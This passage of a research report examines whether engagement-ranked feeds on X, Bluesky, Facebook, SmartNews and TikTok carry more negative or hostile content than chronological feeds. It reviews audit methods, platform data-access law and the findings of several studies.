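| A company's A/B test | The effect of one precise change to the live ranker | Little for the company, but outsiders need its permission or a legal right | Faulty assignment and selective publication |

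Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter in February 2023 is a good model for studies that use browser extensions. Its 806 participants installed a Chrome extension that copied their ranked feed behind an overlay, so they could not see or react to the posts during collection. At the same time, the researchers collected the newest posts from the accounts each participant followed, using Twitter's API, which lets programs request data. Participants then rated posts from both feeds in random order, so that tiredness or a worsening mood would not affect the ratings of one feed more than the other. The comparison excluded adverts and posts from private accounts, so it did not cover everything a user would normally see.

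Researchers can no longer copy this design exactly. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X withdrew free API access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. An extension can avoid the API by reading both of the site's tabs, as the one in Gauthier and colleagues' study did.

Phone apps are the largest gap, since a desktop extension cannot read them. Gauthier and colleagues offered extra payment for running their extension, but only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey did so, and 599 of the 4,965 who completed the second, so the direct evidence about feeds came from roughly one participant in eight. People who use X at a desk may follow different accounts or scroll differently from phone users, and the gap is probably worse for video services that people use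 mainly on phones. Participants can record their phone screens, but recordings may capture private messages and take much longer to analyse. Recording a small subsample would at least show whether phone and desktop feeds differ.

In **data donation**, participants download their records from a platform and pass them to researchers. These files can cover months of phone use, which browser extensions miss, and they suit questions about how what a person watches changes over time. They are weak evidence about ranking. If 25% of the videos in someone's viewing history are negative, the algorithm may have offered 25%, or it may have offered 15% and the person skipped many of the others.

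A researcher can create two identical automated accounts and have one watch every war video to the end while the other skips them. If the researcher repeats the test with enough pairs to rule out chance, any lasting difference between the feeds shows how the algorithm responds to that habit. The test does not show how common the habit is. An account that watches negative videos all day may get an alarming feed that almost no real person receives. Having the account replay a donated viewing history makes the test more realistic, though the account will still lack the person's friends and past.

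**Researcher-built feeds.** Brady and colleagues planned to recruit 1,600 people to Bluesky and randomly assign them to feeds ranked by engagement, ranked chronologically, or ranked to limit toxic posts and very frequent posters. One referee rated the plan's internal validity very high because the researchers would control exactly how the feeds differed, but worried that the setting would be artificial because participants would use new, anonymous accounts without friends, family or colleagues. Another pointed out that participants could meet the minimum requirements by logging in twice a day and liking the first post they saw.

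The first of these referees was also unsure whether the engagement-based ranking was meant to imitate existing platforms. A feed of this kind can show that predicting engagement is enough to raise negativity under known conditions, but not how much X's or Facebook's algorithm raises it, because their data, weights and filters differ. Stray and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, is a compromise because it reordered posts within the feeds that people already used on large platforms.

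Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to X's algorithmic or chronological tab and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, which didn't require X's cooperation. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have been similar in everything else. The method works only on platforms that offer both settings, and it measures the combined effect of ranking and including strangers' posts.

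Not everyone kept to the assigned tab. Compliance was 89% among those who ran the extension, which recorded their use, and 85% of the full sample reported complying always or most of the time. Researchers normally compare people by the tab they were assigned, even if they used the other one, because dropping those who didn't comply would undo the randomisation. This makes the measured difference smaller than the true one. If 85% of each group used the assigned feed and the rest used the other, 85% of one group and 15% of the other would use the algorithmic feed, a gap of 70 percentage points. A true difference of three points in negativity would then appear as 2.1 points.

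Dropout can bias the comparison if one feed drives away a particular kind of user. In this experiment, 22.7% of the people who had to change settings left, compared with 20.9% of those who did not, and the researchers found that selective dropout did not explain their results. Earlier exposure is harder to correct for. About three-quarters of participants had used the algorithmic feed before the study, so their chronological feeds already included posts from accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. Switching the algorithm off after years of use may therefore have a different effect from never having switched it on.

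A platform can run its own **A/B tests**, giving one version of its ranker to a million users and another to a million others, with all their phone use on record. It can also change a single signal in the live system, which no outside method allows. A test that covers a small share of users still misses some effects. Publishers won't change their headlines for 1% of their audience, and posts that become popular in one group can spread into the other.

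Assignment can also fail without anyone noticing. Before publishing the Upworthy archive of headline tests, Matias and colleagues interviewed engineers, read the code and ran simulations, yet they missed a fault that made about a fifth of the tests unreliable. A simple check is to compare the number of users in each group with the number planned. Kohavi and colleagues describe an advertising study with a planned 50:50 split, in which one version got 65,495 views and the other 83,331. Chance would produce such an imbalance about once in 10⁴⁶⁰ attempts. In a feed test, a similar imbalance could arise if a new ranker crashed on old phones, removing their owners from only one group.

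### Estimating a feed that nobody saw

A platform can sometimes estimate the result of an A/B test without running it. If it saves the whole candidate pool, it can re-rank it with another formula and count the negative posts near the top. This gives the order of the posts but not how long people would have looked at them, which affects the viewing weights.

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix handles a similar problem. Part of its system makes some choices at random and records the probability of each. Analysts then weight each observation by one divided by its probability, so less likely choices count for more.

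Suppose that a feed shows a certain post at the top on 10% of 1,000 evening visits and 50% of 1,000 morning visits. Users look at it for 20 seconds in the evening and eight in the morning. The raw average is 10 seconds, because most of the views happened in the morning. With weights of 10 for each evening view and two for each morning view, the average becomes 14 seconds, which is the correct figure for a feed that always shows the post:

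(100 × 10 × 20 + 500 × 2 × 8) / (100 × 10 + 500 × 2) = 14

The method fails if the system never shows a post in some situation, because there are then no views to weight. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable, because a single view can count as thousands. Netflix limits extreme probabilities and requires at least 100 observations for each row of titles on its home page.

Guo and colleagues compared their estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows and measured the loss of engagement. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the measured effects. This is encouraging, although rows of films are more stable than news posts and the tests measured engagement, not tone. The method also accounts for what replaces a removed item. Feed researchers need to do the same, because removing a negative post makes a feed less negative only if its replacement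 is less negative.

### Legal routes to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest legal claim to platform data. Article 40 applies to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, and Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit to the list of these services in August 2026. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts and their like counts, which can supply a baseline of all posts but do not show what appeared in anyone's feed. Researchers need Article 40(4) to get non-public data, which could in principle include candidate pools, ranking scores and records of what each user saw.

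Researchers have got little from Article 40(4) so far. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk on 16 September 2026 by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. By then, regulators had approved no requests for non-public data. Applicants can go through several rounds of questions before a regulator considers approval, and the Irish regulator decides most cases because most of the platforms are based in Ireland. Requests for public data have had mixed results, since each platform has its own procedure and some respond slowly.

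The conditions for 40(4) are strict. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, inside or outside the EU, and have no commercial interest in the work. They need a data protection assessment and secure storage, and must file a separate application for each platform. They must also show that the data are unavailable elsewhere and that the project concerns a "systemic risk" to the EU. A study of negative feeds could qualify, because the risks Peers lists include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. A proposal to study only whether feeds contain more bad news would probably be weaker than one that linked the question to such harm.

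The meaning of "data" is disputed. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and that platforms narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised and ready-made datasets. A monthly average of negativity, for example, would be nearly useless for measuring ranking, because the comparison needs the posts available to each user at each moment. During discussions of the rules, researchers also asked for records of platforms' A/B tests.

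The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. This gives auditors in Europe a ready comparison, but the alternative need not be chronological, and a feed of the most popular posts could be quite negative. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has this option switched on. If platforms comply, a participant who spends weeks on the alternative may return to a ranked feed based on old behaviour, so researchers should record the ranked feed before the switch.

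The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) makes platforms publish the results of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. A platform must describe each version it tested and how the versions affected viewing of, or engagement with, posts that users rate as high or low quality, posts that match or contradict users' expressed preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules.

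The list does not include negative content. If a test doubled the number of distressing news reports in people's feeds, the disclosed results would show the increase only if users had called the reports low in quality or unwanted. The law also doesn't require the underlying data, only descriptions and results, so outsiders could not rescore the posts or check the assignment. Knowing that an experiment took place would still be valuable, since a researcher could then ask for the details.

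The law took effect on 1 July 2025, and the state's attorney general can enforce it. A day earlier, the industry group NetChoice (2025) sued to block it, arguing that it compels speech, exposes trade secrets and demands data from around the world. In July 2026, NetChoice's page on the case still listed the complaint as the latest event. A 2026 amendment, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, leaves the clause on experiments unchanged and requires platforms, from 1 July 2027, to explain how they estimate users' ages.

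### A protocol for an audit

An outside team without privileged access could run the following audit on any platform whose website offers both a ranked and a chronological feed.

1. **Fix the comparison in advance.** Register the definition of "negative", the main baseline and the smallest difference that would matter. Use the chronological feed as the main baseline and a random draw from followed accounts' posts over the past 24 hours as a second.
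2. **Recruit users before posts.** Run a pilot to estimate the intraclass correlation, then spend the budget on more participants. Record how much each person uses the phone app.
3. **Capture both feeds together.** Collect at least 50 posts from each feed within a minute, hide them from the participant during collection, and vary which feed comes first. Repeat at random times over at least two weeks.
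4. **Measure the noise.** For some participants, capture the ranked feed twice in a row. The two copies should be equally negative on average, so a consistent gap would point to a fault in the procedure.
5. **Save the context.** For each post, keep its position, author, time, images and video, and note whether the user follows the account and whether the post is an advert.
6. **Score the posts blind.** Hide the source feed from the coders and correct for the instrument's errors in each feed separately.
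7. **Analyse by user.** Calculate a difference for each participant with fixed position weights, then average across participants. Check how far the result depends on a few posts that appeared in many feeds.
8. **Separate the sources of the difference.** Report followed accounts and strangers separately, and repeat the calculation for the first 10, 20 and 50 posts.
9. **Check the phone gap.** Ask a subsample to record their phone feeds and compare these with their desktop feeds from the same hour.
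10. **Publish enough to permit a recalculation.** Give the negative share of every feed, the difference and the ratio for each baseline, the margins of error, and the number of people who dropped out or whose captures failed.

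## Do ranked feeds on X and Bluesky contain more negative content than chronological ones?

Ranked feeds contained more negative content than chronological ones in the two studies that measured it. Twitter's ranked feed in early 2023 showed angrier, sadder and more anxious posts than its chronological feed, and an engagement-based feed that researchers built on Bluesky in late 2024 showed more negative emotion and less positive emotion. In both studies, anger or moral outrage increased much more than other kinds of negativity. Two other studies of X measured political leaning, types of account and personal values instead of tone, so their evidence is only indirect.

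### Angrier tweets

In the audit described in the previous section, Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, and how strongly they felt those emotions themselves after reading the tweet. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how far left or right it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

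The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
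| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed, but sadder than only about 59%. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations, which would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 77% of the chronological ones.

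The ranked feed changed readers' own feelings less than it changed the emotions in the tweets they saw. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. Instead, people felt more happiness, anger, anxiety and sadness. Happiness rose as much as anxiety and slightly more than sadness, so anger is the main reason to call the ranked feed more unpleasant to read.

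The ranked feed was also more politically hostile. Its tweets expressed more out-group animosity than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations, and its political tweets were on average further from the centre by the same amount. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They answered immediately after each tweet, so the effect may have faded within minutes.

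Participants could have misjudged how angry an author was, especially an author they disagreed with. To check this, the team asked GPT-4 the same questions about each tweet's text and got a similar pattern. The findings also held when the team analysed only the first five tweets in each feed. Milli and colleagues cite a separate audit of Twitter from the same year, by Bouchaud and colleagues, which also found more emotional content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

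The participants were not typical Twitter users. About 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The data are also old. Although the final version of the paper came out in March 2025, Milli and colleagues collected the tweets in February 2023, and X has changed its ranking several times since then.

### Did people want to see these tweets?

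For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So the feed that held people's attention longer also showed them political tweets they wanted less. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this gap between engagement and deliberate preferences, but people may also say they dislike angry politics because it is the more respectable answer.

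Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the participants' own ratings of about 20 tweets each. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and out-group animosity, and more happiness.

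However, the reduction in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A Republican user, for example, might reject a tweet that calls Republicans stupid and keep one that calls Democrats stupid. The feed also became less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed calmer but more of an echo chamber. It also made no significant difference to how participants felt about the two sides, compared with Twitter's own ranking.

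A small change to the rule avoided much of this drawback. With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, so the tie-breaking method decided much of the feed. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets with less out-group animosity, hostile tweets became much rarer and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. This suggests that a platform could combine users' answers with a direct penalty for hostility.

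The simulation probably understates what a platform could do, because it had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from and Twitter's algorithm had selected roughly half of them. That small pool may have contained too few polite tweets from the other side. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might find some that users would welcome.

### Fewer news outlets, more activists

Gauthier and colleagues collected more than 268,000 posts from each of X's two feeds during their summer 2023 experiment. They recorded whether each post was political and what kind of account wrote it, but they did not score the posts for emotion.

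| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political, from any account | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the team estimated that posts by news outlets were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts by political activists were 27% more common. Posts in the ranked feed were also much more popular, with a median of 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed.

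These figures could fit either a more or a less negative feed. If 12.6% of news outlets' posts on X were negative, as in Talaga and colleagues' Facebook data, the ranked feed would contain about two fewer negative news posts per 100 posts. It would also contain about six more posts by activists. If a third of those were negative, the overall share of negative posts would be the same, but users would see fewer reports of floods and murders and more attacks on politicians.

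X's algorithm may also have demoted news outlets for reasons unrelated to tone. Liberal outlets fell from 8.5% of posts to 3.7%, and conservative outlets fell from 3.2% to 1.3%. A preference for conservative content cannot explain why both fell, and a simple preference for bad news could explain it only if news outlets post less bad news than other accounts do.

Milli and colleagues' audit recorded immediate reactions to tweets, while the experiment measured changes over about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations, on an index of policy questions and current events. Their wellbeing and their scores on a combined measure of partisanship and hostility between the parties did not change detectably. Either the ill feeling that people report straight after a hostile tweet does not build up over weeks, or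 it builds up too slowly for an experiment of this size to detect.

### A clash of values is not the same as negativity

The most recent of the four studies measured the values expressed in posts, although it attracted headlines about outrage. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected both of their feeds. A language model then labelled the values in each post.

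The team looked at posts by accounts a user followed, and compared those that reached the user's ranked feed with those that did not. The results therefore cannot be explained by posts from strangers, which might explain the results of the studies by Milli and Gauthier and their colleagues. X's algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed conformity to rules, the security of society, and tradition, and to demote posts that expressed caring, dependability, and concern for everyone's welfare.

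The researchers then ranked the 19 values by their importance to each participant. They compared this ranking with the ranking of values in posts by the accounts the participant followed, and with the ranking of values that the algorithm promoted. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation was 0.30 for followed accounts and −0.15 for the algorithm. So participants followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm promoted posts that, on average, matched those values slightly less well than chance.

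This clash appeared mostly among Democrats, whose own values had an average correlation of −0.23 with the values X promoted. For Republicans, the average was close to zero, at −0.04. In a replication, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

A post can clash with someone's values without being negative. A cheerful post about a village church's hundredth anniversary expresses tradition, so it clashes with the values of a reader who ranks tradition last. A furious post about cuts to a children's hospital expresses caring, which the same reader may rank first. An algorithm that ranked the anniversary post above the hospital post would make the feed more pleasant but clash more with the reader's values. X's algorithm tended to promote tradition and demote caring, so it plausibly had this effect for some readers, though we can't tell from Epstein and colleagues' figures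 how common it was.

The university's own publicity blurred this distinction. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the institute that partly funded the work, describes the algorithm as mistaking outrage for interest. It also reports that posts users object to draw more engagement from them than posts they agree with. The paper's figures point the other way for likes and reposts, and show no strong pattern for replies:

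| Action | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. On average, only replies by Democrats went to posts that clashed with their values, and the clash was slight.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that these replies could still account for much of the clash. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X's 2023 formula gave a reply as many points as 27 likes. If all the other actions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the points. An algorithm trained on this behaviour could learn that a user replies to posts they object to and show them more such posts, leading to more replies.

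The evidence for this loop is thin. The team recorded 961 actions with usable labels, from 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The analysis did not separate arguments from jokes or questions, though most of those who replied may have been arguing. Epstein and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the loop and call for a larger experiment to test it. As an alternative, they suggest that popular posts on X mostly expressed Republican values in 2024, so an algorithm that favoured popular posts would suit Democrats less even if nobody replied in anger.

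Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported part of the explanation. After 404 Media reported on the study, he confirmed that the algorithm had favoured replies and wrote that X knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". This is useful evidence because X could measure the effect directly and had little reason to invent an embarrassing problem.

Bier also claimed that X had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but this claim has weaker support. X's published code contains a rule that favours replies to friends' posts, but Bier gave no figures. Bier said X made the change in July 2026, almost two years after Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds. An outside team would need to repeat the audit to measure its effect.

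### A feed built by researchers

Bluesky let researchers write the ranking algorithm themselves. In an experiment published in Nature in May 2026, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or an alternative designed to be less hostile. The experiment covered eight weeks around the November 2024 US presidential election. The researchers had originally planned to use new, anonymous accounts but instead recruited people who already used Bluesky.

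The team built the engagement-based feed from the posts that had received the most engagement across Bluesky over the past day and week. A search algorithm then picked those most similar to posts each participant had engaged with before. The system did not favour posts for being negative, so any extra negativity came from what people had engaged with.

The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one. The figure for the increase in outrage before the election comes from Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, and the other figures come from a summary of Brady and colleagues' findings. Ranges cover the periods before and after the election.

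| Kind of content | Change in the engagement-based feed |
|---|---|
| Moral outrage | About +37% before the election, +79% after |
| Political content | Up to +57%, after the election |
| Toxicity | +13% to +17% |
| Negative emotion | +7.6% to +14.7% |
| Positive emotion | −2.5% to −11.4% |

These are relative changes, and some of them involve few posts. About 6% of all Bluesky posts were toxic and nearly a quarter were political, according to *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), a Kellogg Insight article from the business school where most of the team works. The chronological feed closely matched these rates, so for every 100 posts, a 13% to 17% increase would add about one toxic post and a 57% increase would add about 14 political posts.

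The direction of the emotional changes is clearer than their size. The classifier for emotional content matched human coders on 76% of posts, and the one for moral content matched them on 82%. If such errors are equally common in both feeds, they usually make a real difference look smaller. The original classifier for posts about social groups was right for only 62% of posts, so the team replaced it with a language model that reached 80% and relabelled every post.

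Small samples can greatly exaggerate how much toxicity a ranked feed adds, as a pilot study shows. In May 2024, the pilot simulated an engagement-based feed of Bluesky's 250 most-liked posts and found 49% more toxicity than on the platform as a whole, but that increase was based on about ten toxic posts. The full experiment, which used a different version of the feed and far more data, found an increase about a third as large.

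### How much of the increase came from ranking?

Brady and colleagues drew the posts in this experiment's chronological feed from all of Bluesky, whereas X's chronological feed draws only from accounts the user follows. Their comparison therefore combines the effects of choosing popular posts, matching posts to each person's interests and setting the final order.

This matters most for political content. All the participants identified with a party, and they probably liked more political posts than the average Bluesky user. An engagement-based feed would therefore show them more politics than a random sample of recent posts would. Some of the 57% increase may reflect interests that participants would also have expressed through the accounts they followed. The same applies to moral outrage, which is common in political posts.

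Matching users' interests probably explains less of the increase in toxicity. According to the summary of Brady and colleagues' findings, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of this engagement. But the engagement-based feed started from posts popular across the platform, so a small group of people who like and share insults could push them into the feeds of many who don't.

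Posts from strangers were more often toxic than posts from followed accounts, which fits this explanation. Across the experiment's feeds, the toxic share peaked at 15.8% for posts from outside participants' networks, compared with 10.0% for posts from inside them, and the gap persisted throughout the study.

Most of the increases were larger after the election, but the election may not have been the cause. Total daily likes, posts and follows on Bluesky also rose more than tenfold between August and December. In a sample of 2,862 users, those who had joined since September expressed slightly more moral outrage than earlier members, though no more toxicity. Random assignment makes the comparison between feeds reliable within each period, but it can't show why the increases differed between periods, because neither the election nor the arrival of new users was randomised.

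Bluesky's users also lean left, so the figures may not hold for a platform with a different audience. The experiment shows that an algorithm can raise outrage and negative emotion simply by choosing posts that people are likely to engage with, but it is best not read as a test of any company's system.

About a fifth of the 1,834 people who logged in to their assigned feed did not finish the study. Dropout ranged from 17% with the alternative feed to 22% with the chronological one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

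### The less hostile alternative

The team called its third algorithm "diversified extremity". It ranked most posts by predicted engagement, but for posts about politics and social issues, it lowered the scores of those that a classifier rated as toxic and raised the scores of those rated as constructive. It also penalised "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, a threshold that about 1% of Bluesky users exceed.

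The formula in the paper's supplement includes an explicit penalty for toxicity. This contradicts Kellogg Insight, which reports that the algorithm was not specifically told to moderate content and presents the drop in hostile content as a by-product of quietening these prolific users. In the reviews that Brady and colleagues published with the paper, a referee of the original plan called the measurement of feed content "almost like a manipulation check", a test of whether the treatment did what its designers intended. The fall in toxicity is therefore unsurprising, and it shows that the penalty worked but not how much the limit on superposters contributed.

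Compared with the engagement-based feed, the alternative contained about 6% to 7% less content about social groups, morality or emotion, and consistently less outrage, toxicity and politics. It also contained slightly fewer constructive posts, even though its formula favoured them. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically by adding an angry sentence to a reasoned argument, and the engagement-based feed strongly promoted outrage. Superposters also wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other people, so the penalty on them removed some of both.

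After the election, people with the alternative feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed, but the alternative did not significantly reduce their sense that the two parties disliked each other. In the same period, the engagement-based feed increased this perceived dislike by about 3.5 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the chronological feed.

Participants were poor judges of how hostile their own feeds were. Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw more toxic content than people with the chronological feed, but their estimate of how much there was on Bluesky was 3.75 points lower on a 100-point scale. They also thought other users were less tolerant of toxic posts than those users really were. Brady suggests in the Kellogg Insight article that insults often provoke objections from other users, and that readers take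 these arguments as a sign of disapproval. A platform could not rely on a survey of users' impressions to find out how toxic its feed is.

### Political hostility and plain negativity

Milli and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations and Brady and colleagues measured them in percentages, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. Comparisons within each study are safer. On Twitter, expressed anger rose about twice as much as expressed sadness or anxiety. On Bluesky, moral outrage rose at least two and a half times as much as negative emotion before the election, and at least five times as much after it.

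Bluesky's engagement-based feed promoted condemnation far more than rude language. Rarity cannot fully explain this difference. A small increase in rare content can be a large percentage increase, but toxic posts were also rare, at about 6% of posts on the platform, and they rose by only 13% to 17%. A filter for insults would therefore miss many of the condemning posts that the feed promoted.

The evidence about plain negativity, meaning unpleasant content that attacks nobody, is weaker. The increase in sadness on Twitter, 0.22 standard deviations, comes closest to measuring it, but the same tweet can be sad, anxious and angry. For example, a senator's furious tweet about a school shooting would raise the average for all three emotions if angry replies moved it to the top of a feed. Some of the increase in sadness may therefore be a side effect of selecting for anger. The negative emotion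 category used for Bluesky has the same problem, because it includes outrage as well as grief.

This uncertainty fits the evidence on engagement. High-arousal negative posts by news sources had a clear advantage in reposts on Twitter, while low-arousal ones had very little. Across 398 news platforms, negative wording had no average effect on clicks. An algorithm trained on such behaviour would probably promote angry posts more than sad ones, and it might not promote ordinary reports of bad news. In 2023, X's ranked feed showed far fewer posts from the outlets that publish most of those reports than its chronological feed did.

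Milli and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could test this without collecting new tweets. They would need to compare how often the two feeds showed tweets that participants rated as sad but not angry.

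## Do Facebook, news apps and video feeds show the same pattern?

These platforms show the same pattern only in part. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook's ranked feed contained more uncivil posts than a chronological one, which fits the results from X and Bluesky, but it also contained less political content. On the news app SmartNews, personalised feeds reflected how strongly each user already preferred bad news. TikTok quickly recommended more sad videos to test accounts that lingered on them, but such tests cannot measure how many real users have feeds like that.

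### SmartNews

Noh and Soroka studied how much of a person's negativity bias is a lasting trait and how much is a passing state, using records of which stories SmartNews displayed and which ones users opened. In 2022 the app had roughly 10 million users in the United States and 50 million worldwide.

Tracking the same people's choices for six months can help separate lasting traits from temporary states. Suppose 30% of the stories one user opens are negative every month, while another user's share rises from 10% in a calm month to 50% in an anxious one. The two might look the same on a single day. Over six months, differences between users' averages point to traits, while changes around each user's own average point to states. The researcher also has to compare choices with what the app offered, since someone who opens 30% negative stories from a feed that is 30% negative has shown no preference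 for them.

Noh and Soroka explain that a personalised feed might satisfy a lasting bias without changing it, whereas a bias that depends on circumstances leaves more room for the feed to alter what people choose. Earlier evidence that the bias is partly lasting came from surveys in which people made five choices between headlines. Their scores correlated with their scores three years later, but choosing headlines in a survey is very different from reading the news on a phone in everyday life.

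The SmartNews records confirmed that some users are consistently more drawn to negative stories than others. The stories the app offered them differed in the same way, so the feeds reflected users' earlier choices. These differences between users don't settle whether the average feed became more negative. In the invented example below, 20% of the available stories are negative, and one user prefers bad news while the other avoids it.

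| | Feed of the user who prefers bad news | Feed of the user who avoids it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Matching and a general rise | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| Matching and a general fall | 22% | 12% | 17% |

In all three rows, the feeds reflect the users' biases. Choosing between the rows would require knowing how negative the stories were that SmartNews could have shown but didn't. A strict cut-off can also raise the average when users merely have different preferences, as in the example of Ana and Ben, so an algorithm that only matches stories to users might not produce the first row.

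### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the largest experiment with chronological feeds, which they ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, they replaced the ranked feeds of a random group of consenting users with chronological ones and left a control group on the usual algorithm.

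| Kind of content | Chronological feed compared with ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Uncivil posts and slurs | Less on Facebook |
| Political posts | More on both platforms |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | More on both platforms |

Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have favoured hostile language, as the ranked feeds on Twitter and Bluesky did. Unlike the ranked feeds of X and Bluesky, it did not favour political posts. One possible reason is that a chronological feed shows more from accounts that post often, and political pages may post more often than friends do. None of the three categories measures valence, so the experiment cannot show whether Facebook's ranking favoured sad or frightening news.

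The result for untrustworthy sources was later disputed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique in *Science*, points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group was using that ranking, so the changes reduced the misinformation it saw. Readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed would.

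The emergency changes could reverse an experiment's result. Suppose, using invented figures, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of posts in the ranked feed and 3% in the chronological one. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share to 2%, an experiment run at that time would find more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed.

The critique concerns misinformation and does not undermine the finding on incivility in the same way. The emergency changes plausibly pushed down hostile posts too, because accusations of fraud are often angry. If so, the ranked feed would normally have contained even more incivility than the experiment found. The dispute does weaken any exact estimate of the gap, because the algorithm of late 2020 may have differed from the algorithm in other years.

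### Sad videos on TikTok

Audits of distressing content have focused on TikTok, whose main feed, "For You", relies heavily on how long people watch each video. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher set up three accounts in France in July and August 2025, each with a stated age of 13. For three to four hours per account, the researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else.

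All three accounts received sad videos within the first five minutes, before they had shown any interest. After 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Within three hours, all three feeds had shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Videos about mental health can be helpful, but none of these appeared to come from professionals or support organisations.

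Amnesty International then ran a more controlled test with 12 automated accounts. Some replayed part of one original account's viewing history, watching each video for as long as that account had, while others watched only harmless videos as a baseline. The software then waited 30 minutes so that TikTok could update its profile of the user. It collected at least 201 recommendations per account without reacting to any of them, so that the results would show how the algorithm responds to a fixed viewing history.

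Almost 13% of the recommended videos were sad when sad videos that the account had watched twice made up 4.9% of its viewing history, and 16% were sad when they made up 7.6%. Watching videos about self-harm and suicide also led to more recommendations of such videos, but the effect was weaker.

Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, propose a measure that suits this design:

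amplification = (share of a kind of content in a user's recommendations / its share in that user's history) − 1

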